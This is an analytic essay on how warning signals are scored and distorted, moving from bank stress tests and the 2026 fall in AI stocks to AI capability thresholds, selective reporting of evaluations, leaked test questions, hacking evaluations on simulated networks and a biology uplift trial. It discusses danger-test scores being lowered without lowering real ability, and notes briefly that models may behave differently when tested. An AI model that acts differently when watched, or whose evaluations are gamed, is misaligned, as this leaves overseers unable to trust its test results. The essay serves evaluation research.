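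Something similar may have happened with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two large American mortgage companies. Their regulator published its stress test in full in 2001. Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen later found that the regulator had left the model's estimates unchanged as the mortgage market changed. The companies kept passing the test until shortly before the government took control of them in September 2008. The outdated estimates were probably a bigger problem than disclosure, but the two are connected, because a regulator that has to consult the public about every major change tends to make fewer changes.

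Publishing a scenario does little harm if the test uses balance sheets from an earlier date, since banks can no longer change them. Publishing the model is riskier because banks can use it to their advantage every year until the regulator replaces it. Regulators could reduce this risk by also running a second, undisclosed model. If banks' results improved on the published model but not on the undisclosed one, supervisors would have reason to suspect that banks were gaming the test.

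### The warnings about AI shares

On 8 October 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the British financial system, warned that a sharp market correction had become more likely. It thought share prices looked stretched, particularly those of technology companies focused on AI, and could fall if investors became less optimistic about AI. The same day, Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, compared valuations with those of the internet boom 25 years earlier. In the IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report, October 2025*, published six days later, staff judged the prices of risky assets to be well above fundamentals and warned of the risk of "sharp corrections".

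Share prices went on to new records, with the S&P 500 and the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite both peaking on 6 October 2026, almost exactly a year after the warnings. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum* (2026) gives the closing levels for that day, when the chipmaker AMD's chief executive was still describing a shortage of computing power.

| | S&P 500 | Nasdaq Composite |
|---|---|---|
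| 14 October 2025 (IMF report) | about 6,640 | about 22,500 |
| 6 October 2026 (record) | 7,819 | 27,600 |
| 5 November 2026 | 7,354 | 24,315 |
| 4 December 2026 | 7,297 | 24,187 |
| Change since the record | −6.7% | −12.4% |
| Change since the IMF report | about +10% | about +7% |

The worst day was 5 November, two days after the US midterm elections. The Nasdaq fell 5.5% and the S&P 500 fell 4.4%, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. Shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell about 9%, and AMD's fell 17%. An index of expected volatility rose by more than 65%.

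The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026) linked the Nasdaq's fall to the Democrats' victory, which investors feared would slow the construction of data centres. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could threaten around 30% of the US capacity due to be added in 2028. The losses fit this explanation, since CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out computing power and depend on new data centres, fell by 10% and 15%, while Amazon and Alphabet, which have many other businesses, lost 2.2% each.

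The timing fits less well, because AI shares had been weakening since mid-October. The election may have set off the worst day of that decline. AI shares fell on 4 November, when investors already knew much of the election result, but the Dow Jones index of large companies rose 3% that day, its best performance after a midterm election since 1982. Interest rates had also climbed in late summer, which hurt companies borrowing heavily to build data centres.

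The selling resumed later in the month. On 20 November the S&P 500 fell 3.7%, its seventh daily loss in a row, and the Nasdaq fell 5.3%, as Troise and Veiga (2026) reported in *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued*. The Nasdaq closed below where it started the year, and so at least about 16% below its record. Shares in the AI developer Anthropic, which had gone public the day before, fell 9.1%.

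Prices recovered part of the loss, then fell again on 4 December, when the Nasdaq lost 2.4%. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reported that Nvidia was expected to miss a deadline for its quarterly accounts. It also reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue had barely grown in two months, to about $50 billion, and was nearly 20% below the company's internal target for the quarter. The weakness was concentrated in technology. Newsday's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) reported that more shares in the S&P 500 rose than fell while the index was losing 1.5%.

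### What the warnings got right

The Bank of England's committee was right about where the market was weak. AI shares led the fall, and they make up so much of the main indices that they pulled down the whole market. The committee had also described a plausible cause, a loss of optimism about AI. The news about OpenAI's revenue fits that description well, but the limits on data centres fit it less well because they restrict how fast companies can build and need not change anyone's view of the technology.

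Neither institution gave a date or a trigger, so their warnings are difficult to score. If a hit means a fall of at least 10% in the S&P 500 within a year of the IMF report, the result depends on whether one uses the date the fall began or the date it reached 10%. It began on 6 October 2026, eight days before the deadline, but did not reach 10% until 20 November, more than a month after it. Whichever date one uses, the warning is a false alarm with a six-month limit and a hit with a two-year limit.

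A fall of 10% is also fairly common. The S&P 500's previous one was in March 2025, so someone who warned of a 10% fall every day would have been right twice in 20 months. The broad indices have not come close to the 40% drawdown that Greenwood and colleagues count as a crash, but some companies' shares have fallen further than that. CoreWeave and Nebius had lost at least half their value within a month of the October record, and the annual cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached almost $13 per $100 of debt.

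The warnings would have been a poor guide for an investor. The Nasdaq rose by more than a fifth between the IMF report and its peak, and even after the sell-off it was about 7% higher than on the day of the report. Someone who sold that day and stayed in cash would have missed that gain, though interest would have made up much of it. A bank deciding how much to lend to data-centre companies had more reason to take the warnings seriously, because it shares in a borrower's losses but not the gains.

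### Did the warnings move prices?

There is no clear sign that markets reacted to the official warnings. The S&P 500 and the Nasdaq closed at records on the day of the Bank of England's warning. The Nasdaq fell 3.6% two days later, but President Trump had threatened China with new tariffs that day. A year later, The Straits Times listed politics, financing costs and doubts about returns on investment among the reasons for the November fall, and did not mention the warnings.

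A small effect could easily have gone unnoticed. If the Nasdaq moves by about 1% on an ordinary day, its ordinary movements over 25 trading days add up to about 5%. Born and colleagues found an average effect of 1.27% over the same number of days, and close to zero for pessimistic reports. Researchers could detect an effect that small only by averaging over many warnings, as Born and colleagues did.

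The warnings may also have limited the rise in prices and so reduced the later fall, which would leave even less to observe. The price record neither supports nor excludes this, and is equally compatible with the simpler explanation that investors ignored the warnings altogether.

### Telling an averted crisis from a false alarm

The IMF and the Bank of England were mainly concerned about damage to the financial system, and a 12% fall in the Nasdaq is too small to test that concern. If banks easily survived a much larger fall, the warnings might have exaggerated the danger, or they might have led banks to protect themselves. Researchers would need to know what banks did after the warnings to tell which explanation was right.

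The most useful record would be a dated list of each bank's loans to AI and data-centre companies, starting before October 2025. If banks that cut these loans after the warnings avoided heavy losses while banks that kept lending did not, the cuts prevented damage. If neither group suffered heavy losses, the danger was probably smaller than the warnings implied. If no bank cut its lending, the warnings could not have prevented any damage.

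Even a clear difference in losses would not show that the warnings caused the cuts, because higher interest rates in 2026 gave lenders a separate reason to be careful. Minutes of the meetings where banks decided on the cuts would help, particularly if they mentioned the warning and predated the rate rises. Such evidence is scarce for governments too. In Germany and Hong Kong, for example, one cannot assume that the warning led to the policy.

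Counting crises will not settle the question. Suppose 17% of warnings precede a crisis when nobody acts, as in the earlier example with a 5% base rate, and action halves that share. A researcher would need about 240 warnings that people acted on and 240 that they ignored to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The 2026 edition of Laeven and Valencia's database lists only 164 banking crises worldwide between 1970 and 2025.

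Losses at individual banks offer far more data than crises do. The Federal Reserve's stress test generally covers banks with at least $100 billion in assets, so researchers can compare losses at banks just above that line with losses at similar banks just below it. This would be more informative than listing more crises that did not happen, although the comparison is imperfect because some banks stay small on purpose to avoid the test.

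Institutions could make the test easier by publishing an estimate of the damage with each warning. The IMF could say, for example, that a 40% fall in AI shares would cost banks a stated share of their capital if they kept their current loans and investments. After a fall of about that size, anyone could recalculate the estimate using what banks held when the fall began. If the recalculated loss matched the real one and was well below the original estimate, banks had reduced the danger before the fall. If banks' holdings had hardly changed and the real loss was far smaller than the original estimate, the warning had overstated the danger.

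## Can AI developers distort the warning signals they respond to?

An AI warning signal is a test result, trend or incident that people read as a sign that an AI system is nearing a dangerous capability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computers. An AI developer usually builds the model, chooses many of the tests, runs them and writes the rule for what happens next, whereas banks face stress tests that somebody else designed. The developer can therefore make a warning go away in several ways, only some of which reduce the danger.

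### How a test result becomes a duty

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or restrict release. Anthropic published the first policy with such thresholds in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, and lawmakers in California, New York and the EU have drawn on them.

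An AI developer describes a danger, picks tests that should reveal it and compares the results with a threshold. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Anthropic turned on stricter protections as a precaution in May 2025 because it could not rule out that its model Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make weapons of mass destruction. The protections include software that screens conversations for dangerous requests, and tighter security around the model's weights, the numbers anyone would need to run a copy.

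Other thresholds are much harder to test. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has one for AI that automates AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also treats the threshold as crossed if it observes or expects the pace of AI progress to double, and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause. If capabilities had been growing ninefold each year, they would now have to grow about 81-fold, or two years' progress in one. No single test score can establish that, so the company has to use its judgement, much as IMF staff do when they rate countries.

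The duty to act is also one that the company has imposed on itself and can rewrite.

### Changing the model

The most direct response to a warning is to make the model less capable of the dangerous task. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, did this before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download it and Moonshot cannot recall it afterwards.

During training, Moonshot noticed that the model was steadily getting better at hacking, although nobody had set out to teach it. According to Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company traced this to security-related text in the general training data and security tasks in a later training stage. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

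*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of the in-house test Moonshot used to measure the effect. The test uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to run an attacker's own code.

| Model | Tasks solved |
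|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The drop from 90.5% to 81% is between two versions of the same model. The score rose over time, and the released model solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor. The cuts removed only about a sixth of the gain.

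An attacker can also retry a failed task. If every task were equally hard and every attempt independent, the model's success rate on a single attempt would be about 54% without the cuts and 43% with them. The released model would solve 89% of tasks in four attempts and 94% in five, so two extra attempts would more than make up for the missing training. These figures are only a rough guide, because real tasks vary in difficulty and the model may never solve some of them.

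Moonshot's defence is that warnings are meant to reduce real danger. It did not want a free model to push the limits of hacking ability, so it kept K3.1 Pro less capable at hacking than closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that defenders need capable models to check old code. If the cuts made the model less useful to attackers, its lower score accurately reflects a lower risk.

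Outsiders cannot yet confirm that they did, because Moonshot owns both the test and the uncut version. British and American government institutes tested the previous model, which scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test that Moonshot did not design (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). No comparable outside result seems to exist for K3.1 Pro.

### When a lower score means less ability

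O'Brien and colleagues studied the same method in biology. They trained several small language models from scratch, some on data without the 8% to 9% of documents that contained suspicious biological terms. They tested the models on harmless facts that stand in for knowledge of biological weapons. When the models had to judge each answer separately, those trained on the filtered data did no better than chance, and their scores in other subjects did not drop.

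A low score could mean that the knowledge is missing or that the model does not show it. To find out which, the researchers tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the models on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models whose makers had suppressed the knowledge after training. One suppression method quickly wore off even when the retraining text was ordinary Wikipedia articles. A low score is therefore much stronger evidence that an open-weight model lacks the knowledge if its developer filtered the training data than if the developer suppressed the knowledge afterwards.

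However, the filtered models did well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer, so a filtered model that can search the web may find what its training left out. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could do the same search, so the model would add less danger than one that already knew the facts. Even so, a test without search tools would understate what the model can do when people use it with them.

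Some test questions are also too easy to guess. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the standard four-option version of the biology test. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also trained models on deliberately false biology documents, expecting scores to fall, but the filtered models' scores often rose. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better. If so, the scores rose without a matching increase in knowledge.

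These results concern facts rather than skills, and they come from models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), whereas Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion. O'Brien and colleagues expect filtering to work best for precise knowledge that appears in few documents. Hacking draws heavily on general programming ability, which Moonshot wanted to keep, so it isn't surprising that Moonshot's cuts achieved less. The obvious next experiment is to retrain the released model on security material and measure how quickly it regains the missing 9.5 points.

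### Changing the rule

Without changing the model, a developer can also change what counts as dangerous or what it must do in response. Anthropic's policy is the easiest to study because the company keeps a public log of its revisions, which covered nine versions by July 2026. The table lists the main changes described in the log (Anthropic, 2026), with a judgement of their direction.

| Date | Change | Direction |
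|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Regular tests every six months instead of three | Looser |
| March 2025 | Two thresholds for AI research instead of one, and a new one for helping state weapons programmes | More detailed |
| May 2025 | Security standard no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| February 2026 | Some safeguards become recommendations for the whole industry, but the company must publish regular risk reports | Looser on action, stricter on disclosure |
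| April 2026 | "Doubling" refers to progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity | Harder to reach than on the other reading |
| May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Unclear |

The timing of two of these changes looks suspicious. The narrower security standard took effect on 14 May 2025, and Anthropic applied it to Claude Opus 4 later that month. The February 2026 rewrite came two weeks after the company said that confidently ruling out the AI research threshold was becoming hard and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

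There is also an innocent explanation. The people who wrote the first thresholds knew little about the systems they would apply to, and a rule's flaws tend to show when someone first has to use it. Revisions would therefore cluster around the time thresholds had to be applied even if the company acted in good faith, so the timing alone does not establish bad faith. Anthropic described the April change as a clarification that did not significantly alter the policy.

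The February rewrite matters most. Until then, Anthropic had committed to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks every developer should do. Anthropic argues that if one careful company pauses while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace. It concedes that this has not happened yet. The policy still commits it to delaying development, if necessary, when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model. GovAI thought that, on balance, being honest about competitive constraints was better than keeping commitments the company would not follow.

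Competitors had already made similar changes. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it first confirmed the change in risk and announced the adjustment. Google DeepMind likewise noted in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. When each company's caution depends on what the others do, one company's lapse can spread, much as withdrawals do in a bank run.

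This is a real weakness, but the looser rules have not stopped developers from issuing warnings. Later in 2025, OpenAI took the precaution of treating ChatGPT Agent as having reached its "high" level for biology and chemistry. When Google DeepMind released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, it warned that revisions within months could reach one of the company's critical levels.

Anthropic's threshold for AI research has also been reached, according to the company. In a share-offering filing dated 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it based this determination on what it expected of future models, not on what it had seen in current ones. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true. A company selling shares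 has legal reasons to disclose such a risk and commercial reasons to sound advanced, so the filing is not pure evidence of candour. Still, a developer that wanted to avoid declaring the threshold reached could have waited until a model clearly crossed it.

Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster, arguing that the risk depends on what developers and governments do. If he is right, AI warnings, like financial ones, can prompt actions that stop them from coming true.

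Readers could judge a rule change more easily if developers reported each new model's results under both the old and new thresholds. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies showing how the wording changed in most versions of its rules, but these do not show whether any model would have crossed the earlier threshold and not the later one.

### Choosing what to report

The best evidence of selective reporting comes from Chatbot Arena, a site that measures models' popularity rather than their danger. It shows users two anonymous answers to the same question and ranks models by which answers people prefer. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let a few companies privately test many versions of a model and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers disclose that they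 work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

The researchers submitted the same model to the site twice, under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069. The difference is within the margin of error of about 20 points either way, but four other models ranked between them. If a company submitted 27 identical models with margins like these, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average.

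A developer would gain from publishing its model's lowest score on a test of dangerous ability. Suppose the threshold is a 50% success rate, the model's true rate is 52%, and each run of the test has a standard error of 3 percentage points. A single run would wrongly put the model below the threshold about a quarter of the time. If the developer ran the test ten times and published the lowest result, that result would be below the threshold about 95% of the time.

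Nobody appears to have caught a developer doing this with a danger test. That is only mildly reassuring, because an outsider who sees one published score cannot tell how many runs came before it. Developers have good reasons to test several versions, and choosing the least dangerous one for release is a sensible use of the results. It becomes a problem when the versions do not really differ, or when the public sees only the favourable scores. Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit private testing to, say, three versions at a time. For danger tests, it would help if developers at least stated the number of versions and runs behind each result.

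A model can also score low because its testers didn't try hard enough to draw out its abilities. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had omitted basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as asking it to reason step by step. The company thought it unlikely that this had hidden much ability. It deserves credit for disclosing the omission, but readers could not have learned of it from the scores alone.

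A developer can also distort a signal by training a model on material that resembles the test. This may change the score much more than it changes the ability the test is supposed to measure.

### Mythos Preview as a warning and an advertisement

Developers do not always gain from making a model look safe. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* recounts that on 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release. It gave selected organisations access so they could find and repair flaws in their own software, and offered up to $100 million in usage credits for this work, which it called Project Glasswing.

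A developer that calls its model too dangerous to sell is also telling customers that the model is very good. *Against credulous AI hype*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that readers should treat the documents that accompany a new model as advertising aimed at customers and investors. The Mythos announcement did attract interest, and Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) described companies and governments around the world clamouring for access. But a developer loses sales by holding a product back, which makes the warning more believable than a press release alone.

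Opinion was divided in the following weeks. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) quoted a user who said that the model's main advance was to find more flaws with simpler instructions. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host whose video about the model had drawn criticism as alarmist, put himself at "50/50" on whether people had overstated its abilities, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*

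The most useful check is *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), by the research group Epoch AI. It combined about fifteen hacking tests, most of which measure how well a model can exploit a known flaw. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which some sceptics considered just as good, was about three months ahead, with a range of one to five months. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which reports the UK AI Security Institute's own tests, also found an improvement over earlier models.

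Part of the disagreement was about which model people had tested. Some published scores came from an early version of Mythos Preview that performed about as well as GPT-5.5, but Anthropic's partners received a much stronger version. Many of the first comparisons also used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum, so the tests could not show the gap between them.

It is less clear whether Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Twenty-one large organisations reported 142% more serious flaws in April than their 2025 average, and 262% more in May. These increases are weaker evidence than they look, because Anthropic's warning had itself led to a surge in spending on the search. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid to run them as widely. The warning had changed the indicator, much as a central bank's statement can change the share prices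 that supervisors watch.

Epoch AI cites the software library curl as a harder case. Its maintainers had already checked the code with several AI tools, and Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that the model was better than earlier tools. Curl is only one project, and an unusually well-checked one, but the result suggests that earlier models were already good at finding flaws. Epoch AI thought Mythos Preview's advantage more likely lay in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

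Anthropic's warning was therefore well founded about exploiting software flaws but unproven about discovering them, and it probably helped to sell the model either way. A motive to advertise does not make a warning false, but it is a good reason to wait for an outside test. It is also unclear how many attacks the restricted release prevented. Researchers would need to know which flaws the partners repaired before attackers found them, and whether other tools would have found those flaws in time.

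### A test for distortion

After a developer has responded to a warning, the best way to check the score is to see whether it still predicts performance on a measure that nobody has optimised. Loan arrears can serve as this kind of check on the credit gap for banks. For AI, an outside group could write a second set of tasks and keep it private.

Suppose earlier models scored about 10 percentage points lower on the private tasks than on the published test. A developer then responds to a warning, and its model's score on the published test falls from 80% to 60%. The table shows how to interpret the model's score on the private tasks.

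| | Published test | Private test |
|---|---|---|
| Before the response | 80% | 70% |
| Afterwards, if ability fell | 60% | 50% |
| Afterwards, if only the score fell | 60% | 70% |

A private score of about 60% would suggest that roughly half of the improvement was real.

In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, training made a test score misleading by raising it rather than lowering it. They trained versions of a model on different amounts of data from Chatbot Arena. Increasing the Arena data from none to 70% of the training mixture raised the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made of similar questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but brought little benefit on other tasks. Someone who looked only at ArenaHard would have thought the model had improved far more than it had.

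The private test has to be hard enough that two very different models don't both score near the top, as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did. It also requires results from several earlier models to establish the normal relationship between the two scores. It will stop working if developers start training for it, since Goodhart's law applies to private tests too.

Kimi K3.1 Pro would be a good first case. Moonshot could let an outside group run both the released model and the uncut version on ExploitBench, without publishing the uncut one. If the released model did clearly worse on this test too, that would mean the cuts had reduced a general ability to write exploits. If the two scored about the same, the cuts would have mainly affected what Moonshot's own test measures. Neither Moonshot nor the three American developers appear to have published such a comparison for a model they changed in response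 to a warning.

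## Can AI evaluators and forecasters distort the signals too, and what would protect them?

Government institutes, universities and independent companies also test AI models. They have less reason than a developer to want a particular score, but they can still produce a misleading one. They decide which questions to ask, how long a model may work on them and when to replace a test, and publishing a test can affect later models.

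### Leaked questions

Developers train models on huge amounts of web text, which may include the questions and answers of published tests. A model can then score well by recalling the answers. Suppose a model could work out 60% of the answers on a test, but a quarter of the questions had leaked and it had memorised their answers. It would score 70%, getting all of the leaked quarter right and 60% of the rest.

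On a test of dangerous knowledge, the extra 10 points make the model look more dangerous than it is, because a few memorised answers add little to what someone could do with it. If the developer removed the leaked questions from its next model's training data, the score would drop to 60%, which would look like a successful response to a warning even though hardly anything had changed.

Memorising helps less with practical tasks, such as breaking into a simulated computer network, but it may help a little. For example, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published a paper describing one of its simulated networks, and future models may train on that paper.

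### Tests that models outgrow

Evaluators replace tests that have become too easy, which makes it harder to measure change over time. AISI has done this repeatedly since 2023, moving from questions to short hacking exercises and then to whole simulated networks. No model could complete AISI's expert-level exercises before April 2025, but a year later Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of them.

By then AISI was also using The Last Ones, a simulated network of a small, weakly defended company. A full attack takes 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. Another network, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system. Mythos Preview got stuck on its ordinary office computers, so the failure did not show that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. A newer version later solved both networks, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of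 10 Attempts*. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results for a much better defended network.

| Reported | Network | Model | Full solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview | None |
| Later in 2026 | The Last Ones | Newer Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| Later in 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
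| Later in 2026 | Cooling Tower | Newer Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | All 11 finished runs |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts are too few to measure small improvements. If two equally good versions of a model made ten attempts each and solved nine in total, their scores would differ by three or more in over a third of cases. But the newer version's success on Cooling Tower makes it more likely that the improvement is real.

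The December results are much clearer. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps and did not plant a route for models to find. Its chief executive had expected the network to hold "for a lot longer", as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

But the results do not continue the series that began in April. AISI has not reported results on Zero Energy for Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, and says it expects to test other companies' models. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, which shows that the network was not easy and that GPT-6 Astra was a big step up. The pass rates don't show how big, because one model always failed and the next always passed. Time and cost are more informative. GPT-6 Astra's median solution took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

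AISI also disclosed a setup error that gave the models more initial access than intended. The network had no active defenders, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The result is therefore strong evidence that the models can take over a well-secured network once they have a foothold, and weaker evidence that they can get in from outside. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage, the error cannot explain why the newer models did so much better. AISI could resolve this by repeating the test with the error corrected. A dozen runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $2,000, based on the median cost per run.

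Evaluators can continue a series of scores when they change tests by giving the same models both the old test and the new one. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) took this approach. When the best models passed 80% on its 52 standard problems, the study kept that set as a fixed reference, added 25 harder problems, and tested thirteen models on both sets. Seven models soon solved between 22 and 25 of the harder problems, and their scores were too close to rank.

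Forecasts have gone out of date as quickly as the tests. AISI estimates the length of the longest hacking task, in hours of expert work, that models can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it thought this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to every 4.7 months, and newer models then beat that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over a year, the length would grow 2.8-fold at the slower rate and 5.9-fold at the faster one.

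These estimates also depend on the limit AISI set of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. On the simulated networks, Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens. A low limit makes it cheaper to compare models, but it understates what an attacker with more money could do.

### Choosing questions that models get wrong

Evaluators can also make models look weaker than they are. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The Google researchers gave each candidate question to five models, four times each, and kept it only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong in a way that would seem absurd to a reader.

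If every model had a 99% chance of answering each candidate question correctly, 18% of the questions would still get at least one wrong answer out of 20. Those questions would be no harder than the rest, so the models would get 99% of them right on a fresh attempt. In practice, some questions are harder for models, and the rule selects those more often. The exam can therefore show which kinds of easy question still cause trouble (visual perception accounts for 73% of wrong answers), but not how often a model fails in everyday use.

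The top five models gave the right answer 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average was 86%. Part of that drop is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time will get four independent answers all right only 89% of the time. The stricter score is still useful to anyone automating a task who cannot check each answer.

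Choosing test questions because models fail them can also select faulty questions. *From Small to Large* (2026) lists 107 medical questions that all twelve of its models got wrong. One refers to a figure that is missing from the data, and another has no properly formed correct answer. No clinician has reviewed the 107, so nobody knows how many are faulty.

Google is offering $50,000 in prizes for tasks that the best models still fail, according to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026). This is a good way to find problems to fix, but the resulting list will reveal little about how common they are, and it will go out of date. SimpleBench, a test with many trick questions, once included the statement that ordinary people outperform every model, but that statement is now crossed out. The test's human score of 83.7% came from only nine people.

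Models may also behave differently when they are being tested than in ordinary use.

### When no harm follows a warning

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform both hacking and defence within months. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that by September software makers were releasing fixes at record rates, but attacks had not increased to match. That was still true at the start of November, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). The Linux kernel project alone had fixed more than a thousand flaws in the previous month.

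At that point, people could have called the warning a false alarm or credited the repairs with preventing attacks. But three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

The centre added that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, often with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. Repairing newly discovered flaws would not have stopped those attacks. The warning therefore looks right about attackers adopting AI, but it is unclear how many other attacks the repairs prevented. The size of the rise is also uncertain, since an agency that starts looking for signs of AI in attacks will probably find more.

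Safeguards make it even harder to learn from an absence of harm. OpenAI reports that in its tests of attempts to trick a model into helping with hacking, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If few people misuse the model, that could be because the refusals work or because the model would not have helped them much anyway. Researchers can tell which by studying a model with its safeguards off, as AISI did for hacking and a group of researchers has done for biology, with human volunteers.

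### A direct check of a biology warning

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) came close to testing the concern about weapons that led Anthropic to tighten its protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to learn, without a human teacher, techniques for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The volunteers worked with a harmless virus.

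The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including the Opus 4 series, without the software that normally screens for dangerous requests. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

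| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' and forecasters' average prediction | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The forecasters were clearly wrong about how many people would succeed with AI. If the true rate had been 27%, about 21 of the 77 would have finished, and a result as low as four would have been extremely unlikely. But the trial did not disprove their forecast that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25, which falls within the 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a doubling.

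Other measures suggest a modest benefit. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Combining all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. The trial makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models have a very large effect on novices. Anthropic had warned only that it could not rule out significant help, and the trial does not refute that.

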